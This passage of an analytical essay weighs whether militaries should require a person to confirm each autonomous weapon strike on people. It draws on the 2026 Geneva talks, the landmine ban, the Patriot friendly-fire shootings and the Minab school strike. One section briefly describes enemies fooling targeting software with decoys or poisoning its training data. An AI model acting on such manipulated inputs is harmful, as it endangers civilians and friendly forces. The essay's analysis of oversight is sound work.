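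The conference adopted a much weaker plan, under which its group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of its 128 members can block the outcome.

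Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the mandate shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
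3. On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol" that nobody seemed able to define.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases that disappeared overnight. It had blocked the agenda on the first day, so the talks had to continue informally, and it kept out observers, including the European Union (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Løvold says the head of the Russian delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Officially, Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

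The United States preferred voluntary standards and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold says it chipped away at the text alongside Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused the Russians of filibustering in bad faith, but said the Americans had been looking for a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, since the Americans may have sincerely wanted an agreement that didn't bind them.

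Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as reluctant. France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict mandate, but by the end of the conference France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. But around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

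So critics have good reason to expect Russia to reject a confirmation rule. But it is awkward for American critics to rely on other countries' refusal when their own government was refusing too. We also can't tell from the votes how large any government thinks g is, because a government would resist a treaty whether it was sure it needed machines to kill people without approval or merely wanted to keep the option.

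Løvold thinks countries serious about rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could write a stronger treaty faster, but probably without Russia or the United States, which is the situation Nasu and Korpela warned about.

### What China says and does

China's position is harder to describe than Russia's. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", once states had agreed what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. China was more forthcoming in Geneva a year later, when it was among the countries that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian.

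But a protocol on China's terms might prohibit very little. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a weapon has to have five characteristics before it is "unacceptable":

- it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill;
- no person intervenes or has control at any stage of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
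- it learns by itself and develops beyond what people expected.

China suggests prohibiting weapons that have all five characteristics. An ordinary anti-personnel mine has the first four, but it doesn't learn, so the ban would not cover it. The ban also would not cover a drone that attacked infantry without human confirmation if an operator could recall it, or if it attacked only people who looked like soldiers.

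In the same paper, "acceptable" weapons are those that always stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. That amounts to a veto, and Mako likewise thinks China's approach is closer to keeping a person on the loop than to requiring approval of each strike. A drone with no radio that attacks anyone carrying a rifle, and never learns anything new, fits neither the "acceptable" nor the "unacceptable" category.

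Supporters of a confirmation rule can cite China's request in the paper that the UN experts distinguish anti-personnel weapons from anti-equipment ones, since such a rule would have to do the same. But China doesn't propose stricter treatment for anti-personnel weapons, and it wants each country to choose its own controls for acceptable weapons.

China abstained in November 2025 when 156 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for work on autonomous weapons to be completed. The United States and Russia voted against it. Mako calls China's stance comfortable and low-risk, because it sounds humanitarian without ruling out the weapons China is developing. China (2025) describes its approach to military AI as responsible and constructive, and points out that it has helped other countries clear tens of thousands of landmines and other munitions, though China has never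 joined the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

In the same week as the Geneva conference, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding reportedly concerns major decisions, which would clearly include starting a bombing campaign but may not include a drone's attack on three men in a trench.

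China hasn't fought a large war since 1979, so there is no recent battlefield record to compare with its statements. It would probably accept a ban on weapons it doesn't want. On present evidence, it has not accepted a rule that a person must approve each strike on people, and the critics are right not to count on it to do so.

### The mine ban as a confirmation rule

Governments have already tried to put a person back in control of landmines, which kill people automatically. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but couldn't agree to ban them. Governments that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the CCW and signed it in Ottawa in December 1997.

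For anti-personnel mines, the Ottawa treaty works much like a confirmation rule. It bans munitions that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but doesn't ban the same explosive if a soldier watches the ground and sets it off. A Claymore, which fires steel balls in one direction, is therefore legal when a soldier triggers it but illegal when it is rigged to a tripwire.

In 1996 the ICRC published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, of what armies had gained from mines that detonate automatically. Blagden examined 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Their tactical value was marginal at best and depended on conditions that were hard to meet. Laying and recording mines properly was slow, expensive and dangerous, so armies in combat seldom did it.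 Soldiers also had to watch a minefield and cover it with fire, or the enemy could clear a path.

The study's most useful finding for defenders of confirmation is that soldiers have to watch the minefield anyway. If so, giving one of them the switch adds little work. But the ICRC was already calling for a ban when it published the study, which judged mines by whether they decided the war. That is a hard test for any single weapon, and a mine that only saved one platoon would fail it.

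President Clinton's administration had set 2006 as its target for joining the Ottawa treaty if the Pentagon could find substitutes for antipersonnel mines in time. *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a US National Research Council report, concluded that new technology could replace some of the mines by then, but not all. Later technology might replace the rest while still doing the jobs that armies wanted mines to do. On this evidence, putting a person back in control reduces military capability at first, but the loss shrinks as the equipment improves.

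### Spider

One of the substitutes became the US Army's Spider. Each munition throws out tripwires and holds six small grenade launchers that together cover a full circle. When someone touches a wire, the munition alerts a soldier at a control station, who decides whether to fire. One station can control up to 63 munitions, or 378 grenades.

The designer of such a system can put the tripwire ahead of where the grenade explodes, so the operator's delay matters less than it would for a gun. An intruder running at 5 metres a second covers 25 metres during a five-second decision and is still inside the defended area. If he turns back, the obstacle has worked.

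The army spent most of a decade developing Spider, and Pentagon testers criticised its reliability and complexity. Unlike a buried mine, Spider needs batteries, a radio and shifts of operators, and an enemy who finds the control station can disable everything connected to it. Spider therefore shows that a soldier can replace a tripwire, but not that the resulting system is as cheap or as robust as a mine.

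The early design also had a "battlefield override", a software setting that would have let the victim set off the munition. Human Rights Watch objected that this would turn Spider into the kind of mine the Ottawa treaty bans. The army eventually dropped the feature. If the army had kept it, an inspector could not have told by looking at a Spider whether the override was on.

### The countries that left

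Five countries on or near Russia's border have since left the treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. All five gave the required notice, and none was at war.

Poland and the three Baltic states' main argument for leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines was that their likely enemy did not accept the ban. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. In a joint statement in March 2025, the four countries' defence ministers said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their forces to have flexibility and freedom of choice, and they wanted to show that they would use every necessary measure to defend themselves.

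Only part of that is about what mines do in battle. When the ministers announced their recommendation, Estonia's defence minister said the country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines. In terms of the game, Estonia was giving up the promise without yet getting the gain, perhaps because it hoped Russia would worry about what Estonia might do next.

Finland, which shares about 1,340 kilometres of border with Russia, made a more specific military case. Its commanders pointed to Russia's use of infantry in large numbers in Ukraine, in effect disputing Scharre's premise that massed infantry attacks no longer work. After joining the treaty in 2012, Finland had worked on an alternative, a jumping explosive charge that a soldier would trigger, but it still decided to leave the treaty.

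Bombardment is a better reason than the number of operators, since shells can kill operators and cut their cables while leaving many buried mines in working order. Mines are also cheap, and conscripts can lay them quickly. The number of operators doesn't seem a sufficient reason. If one person could watch 2 kilometres of front, 100 kilometres would need 50 people at a time, or 150 in three shifts, and Finland's wartime army is about 280,000 strong.

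Ukraine's case was different because it was already at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 to take the country out of the treaty. Under the treaty's terms, a withdrawal couldn't take effect until the war ended, so in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending its obligations instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other members objected. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that the ban gave Russia an unequal advantage.

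The withdrawals are good evidence that states will drop a rule of this kind when they feel threatened by a neighbour that ignores it, but weaker evidence of how much the rule hampered their defence. None of the six governments published a comparison showing that mines set off by their victims stop more attackers than munitions set off by a soldier. Governments also have to reassure voters and allies, and leaving a treaty is a visible way to do it.

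### Where mines are a poor guide

Much of a mine's military value comes from slowing or diverting soldiers who think the ground is mined, which doesn't require killing anyone. A drone that hunts people is useful mainly when it finds them, and it can move to where the enemy is and attack on the first day of an offensive. Blagden's low estimate of what mines achieve therefore doesn't automatically apply to these drones.

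Mines and drones also differ in the harm they do. A mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and it may lie in a field for decades after the war. A drone's battery runs out, often within an hour, and its software is at least designed to tell soldiers from civilians. Campaigners for the mine ban could point to thousands of maimed civilians in countries already at peace. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have far fewer documented victims, which makes it harder to persuade a government to give up a useful weapon. Unlike a mine, however, a drone can search for people in places they had no reason to think dangerous.

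It is probably easier to keep a person in control of a mine than of a drone. A mine stays where soldiers put it, so a buried cable can connect it to its operator, whereas a drone many kilometres away may have only a radio link that the enemy is jamming.

A confirmation rule for drones is also easier to reverse than a ban on mines. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines under the treaty, so it has to make or buy new ones before it can use the right it has regained, and its neighbours can watch it do so. An army that removed the confirmation step from its drones could already have the whole fleet in service, and it wouldn't have to give anyone six months' notice if the rule was only its own policy.

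## What confirmation gives back

An army that stops waiting for a person's approval gains time but loses a check on its own mistakes. In the game between armies A and B, that loss was part of c, an invented number for the disadvantages of dropping the rule. Some of these mistakes hurt the army that makes them, so even a commander with no interest in law or morality has a reason to want them caught.

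An operator who looks before each strike might stop an attack on the army's own soldiers or avoid wasting a drone on a dummy or a corpse. The operator might also spot a trick that fools the software, or notice that someone is trying to surrender. The value of this check depends on how often the software is wrong and how often the operator catches the mistake.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how Patriot, an air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, came to shoot down friendly aircraft in automatic mode. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on air defences such as Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

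Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to misidentify objects. Early studies found the software too "brittle", meaning that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the army came to trust it. Hawley urged caution in 1992, but this had no effect.

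During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. These were 2 of its 11 engagements against targets it had classified as ballistic missiles. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot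 in the heat of the moment.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the launchers. The F-18 case is therefore good evidence for making a weapon wait until someone approves a particular target. It also shows that the approval step needs careful design, because the officer did not mean to approve anything when giving the order that fired a missile.

The history also partly supports the critics. Hawley thinks intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to control directly, so returning to semi-automatic mode didn't fully solve the problem. And a confirmation rule for strikes on people wouldn't have applied in either case, because both victims were aircraft.

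### An order that wounded two Rangers

People sometimes shoot at their own side even when no automatic mode is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in an August 2009 battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into the 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers looking through powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

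Ramos still thinks a person should make such decisions. Ramos writes that AI might have changed the outcome that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but that it should have informed the decision instead of making it. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But on a street, a crouching child might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses context and behaviour to judge which.

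An objector can use the same story, because Ramos was the human who gave the confirmation. Ramos was a trained leader with air support, good radios and elite soldiers, but looked at the evidence and wrongly said yes. Few people perceive the world accurately and understand it rationally after 20 hours of fighting, but Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who does both.

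I think the objector is right that the story doesn't show people judge better than machines. Ramos also says that AI "structurally" can't replace human judgment in close combat, which is a strong claim about software that keeps improving. But the story does support having two checks that can fail separately. Suppose software would wrongly approve 5% of proposed attacks on friendly soldiers and a person would wrongly approve 10%. If the mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 0.5% of those attacks. If the same misleading evidence fools both, the figure could be as high as 5%, which is no better than using the software alone.

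In Khowst, the reports were all consistent with each other, but they may not have been independent. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see an enemy when something moves. A second check is most useful if it uses information the first one lacked, such as another patrol's reported position.

Two incidents from 2026 show that friendly fire remains common enough to matter, though neither helps much in comparing people with machines. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that an American pilot had to eject on December 4 because of a mistake by another US aircraft. Earlier in the year, friendly fire brought down three American F-15s in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* left open whether a Kuwaiti jet or a Patriot battery had fired.

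### Who identifies people better?

Bo, replying to Heller, disputes the opposite exaggeration, that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. To settle this, somebody would have to show operators and software the same footage, including scenes of farmers with tools, wounded men and friendly soldiers, and count the mistakes each made. The hit rates that manufacturers advertise for terminal guidance can't settle it, because they measure how often drones reach the targets their pilots chose, whether or not the pilots chose correctly.

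But confirmation can help even when people are less accurate than the software, because they can still catch some of its mistakes. The most useful results from such a test would therefore be how many of the software's mistakes the operators noticed and how many of its correct identifications they rejected.

### Tricks and decoys

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that human approval has military value because software can be deceived. An enemy who can predict how software will respond can design something to fool it. In one demonstration, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the software makes the mistakes the enemy wants.

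Software can fail in a new place even when no enemy interferes with it. The group says the Pentagon's Maven software was first trained on imagery from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until the Americans added images from there.

A driver would still recognise the stop sign, so a person can catch at least some of these errors. Human confirmation helps most when an army has thousands of identical drones, because a pattern on a jacket that fools one will probably fool them all until engineers change the software, while human operators are less likely to all make the same mistake.

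Scharre's favourite example of a person rejecting a false alarm is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983 a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. As Scharre tells it on 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew that the satellites were new and might not work, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction.

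Petrov used facts that weren't on the screen, and he had a second source to call. He had minutes to think and still put the odds at about 50/50. An operator with ten seconds and one blurry picture of a trench is in a much weaker position. The first attackers on the Gaza border looked like local farmers, a disguise that could fool a soldier as easily as a computer.

Decoys and corpses are a more common problem. A heated dummy or a man who died an hour ago may match the software's profile of a soldier. An operator might notice that the target hasn't moved, especially if someone has already attacked there. If software wastes one strike in twelve this way, the army needs as many extra drones as if it lost one strike in twelve while waiting for approval.

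The one-in-twelve figure for waste is hypothetical, like the figure for delay. Better software could also wait for movement or keep track of where it had already struck. Decoys can still hurt an army that keeps the confirmation rule by filling its operators' screens. At 10 seconds each, rejecting 100 dummies takes one operator nearly 17 minutes. That is a smaller loss than 100 drones, unless real soldiers escape in the meantime.

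### Enemies who can surrender

A soldier who surrenders stops fighting, may give up a position without a battle, and can answer questions afterwards. So an army gains if enemy soldiers believe it will spare them if they surrender.

Suppose a man in a trench thinks he has a 70% chance of surviving if he stays there. If survival is all he cares about, he will surrender only if he thinks that is safer. If he expects every drone to attack anything shaped like a man, he will expect to be killed when he comes out, so he may as well keep shooting. Confirmation could change his mind if he knows that a person will look at him before any strike and has orders to accept a surrender.

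Relying on a human operator to accept surrender has several problems. The operator may approve the strike before the man raises his hands, and then lose the link. The man can't see whether the drone has an operator, so he has to rely on what he has heard about the army that sent it. Some soldiers will pretend to surrender so that the drone goes away. Software might also learn to recognise raised hands, without the anger that could make a person ignore them.

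The Russian soldier whom CSIS quoted surrendered after seeing only drones, so soldiers do sometimes surrender in those conditions. But his account doesn't show that human confirmation made the difference. Interviewers could ask prisoners whether they thought a person was watching, and whether they would have surrendered otherwise. Without such evidence, the surrender argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

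### An operator who approves everything

All these gains depend on the operator sometimes rejecting a strike. If a tired or hurried operator approves whatever appears on the screen, confirmation delays the army's strikes without providing any of the gains. I think this is the best argument against the rule, because it doesn't assume that people are slow or that software is perfect.

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily "automation bias". Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research by Cummings and others showing that it gets worse under time pressure. Boredom is a problem too. After the Patriot shootings, the general in charge of the army's air defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the army had trusted the system naively, hadn't trained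 its crews to oversee it, and hadn't accepted that watching a machine is a different job from operating one.

Approval by a person who doesn't check the target can be worse than no approval. If engineers expect a person to catch mistakes, they may let the software propose targets on weaker evidence. The person may then approve a target without checking it, assuming that the software wouldn't have proposed a bad one.

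Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a delay of at least 5 seconds before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defences. It says people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little after about 7. One of its two sources for this is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars work out what is happening around them. A driver looking for other cars has an easier task than an operator deciding whether a man is a soldier, so 5 seconds may be too short.

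A compulsory five-second pause may also be too long for some fights. The soldier at the wall was visible to the gun for less than five seconds. The pause gives operators time to object, but careless ones will just wait and then press the button. The group concedes that operators also need training and a screen that explains the recommendation.

An army can't tell from approval rates alone whether its operators check strikes before approving them. If the software is right 98% of the time, a perfect operator approves 98 strikes in 100, and one who never looks approves all 100. A better test would be to add recorded pictures of dummies, friendly soldiers and surrendering men to the queue, with the weapon disconnected, and count how many the operator rejects, since an operator who rejects none of them is providing no protection.

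### The school in Minab

The American strike on the girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, is the worst recent example of human approval failing to stop a mistake. The Pentagon hasn't published its findings, so most of what follows comes from officials and former officials who spoke to reporters. The death toll is uncertain. O'Connor gives 156, while Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that Iranian state media put it at 182, including 168 children.

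The reports describe a series of missed chances:

1. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site, which the United States had listed as a naval facility. The analyst recorded them in a tool that had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. This comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
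2. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The imagery was reportedly seven years old by the time of the strike.
3. The database carried warnings that intelligence about some targets was badly out of date. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets.
4. Commanders could have ordered an extra check of the intelligence, known as target vetting. It is optional, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone ordered it.

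The role of AI is disputed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the site was probably on a list people had compiled over decades. His sources blamed human analysts and thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. The reports that O'Connor cited eight months later partly blamed over-reliance on AI.

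Whichever account is right, people were involved at every stage, and their approval didn't prevent the strike on the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery a targeter receives "is just the start" of checking a target. Nobody seems to have taken the next step of comparing the old picture with something newer.

That supports the critics' claim that a person's confirmation can be worthless. It doesn't support removing the person, because an autonomous weapon working from the same database would have attacked the same building. A confirmation rule for strikes on people wouldn't have applied, since the intended target was a building. The most promising remedy in these reports, favored by some targeting experts, is software that checks people's work by comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anything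 odd for a person to review.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Cohen's sources said that by early July the military hadn't ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official said a separate investigation had replaced it. Operators approving later strikes can't learn from that investigation if its lessons are kept secret.

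### Weighing bad strikes against lost ones

Confirmation helps an army militarily if

bad strikes prevented × average cost of a bad strike > good strikes lost × average value of a good strike

Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes on people, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad, and an ordinary good strike is worth 1 point. All numbers in this example are illustrative, and the points cover only military consequences, not the value of the lives.

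| Kind of bad strike | Number | Military cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a dummy or a corpse | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| On a civilian or someone surrendering | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| On the army's own soldiers | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| All bad strikes | 50 | | 95 |

If operators catch 60% of each kind of bad strike, they save the army 57 points. Suppose delay loses 4% of the good strikes, or 38 points, and operators wrongly reject another 1%, or 9.5 points. The army loses 47.5 points in total, so it comes out 9.5 ahead. It breaks even if operators catch half of the bad strikes. If they approve everything, the army still loses the 38 points to delay and gains nothing.

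Better software would turn the result against confirmation if it made only 10 bad strikes instead of 50, in the same proportions. Operators who caught all 10 would save only 19 points, less than the 47.5 points lost through confirmation.

The other change is to give more weight to important targets, like the rocket team at the bridge in the critics' example. If 2 of the 38 strikes lost to delay were against such targets and worth 20 points each, the army's losses would rise from 47.5 points to 85.5, and its operators would have to catch 90% of the bad strikes to break even.
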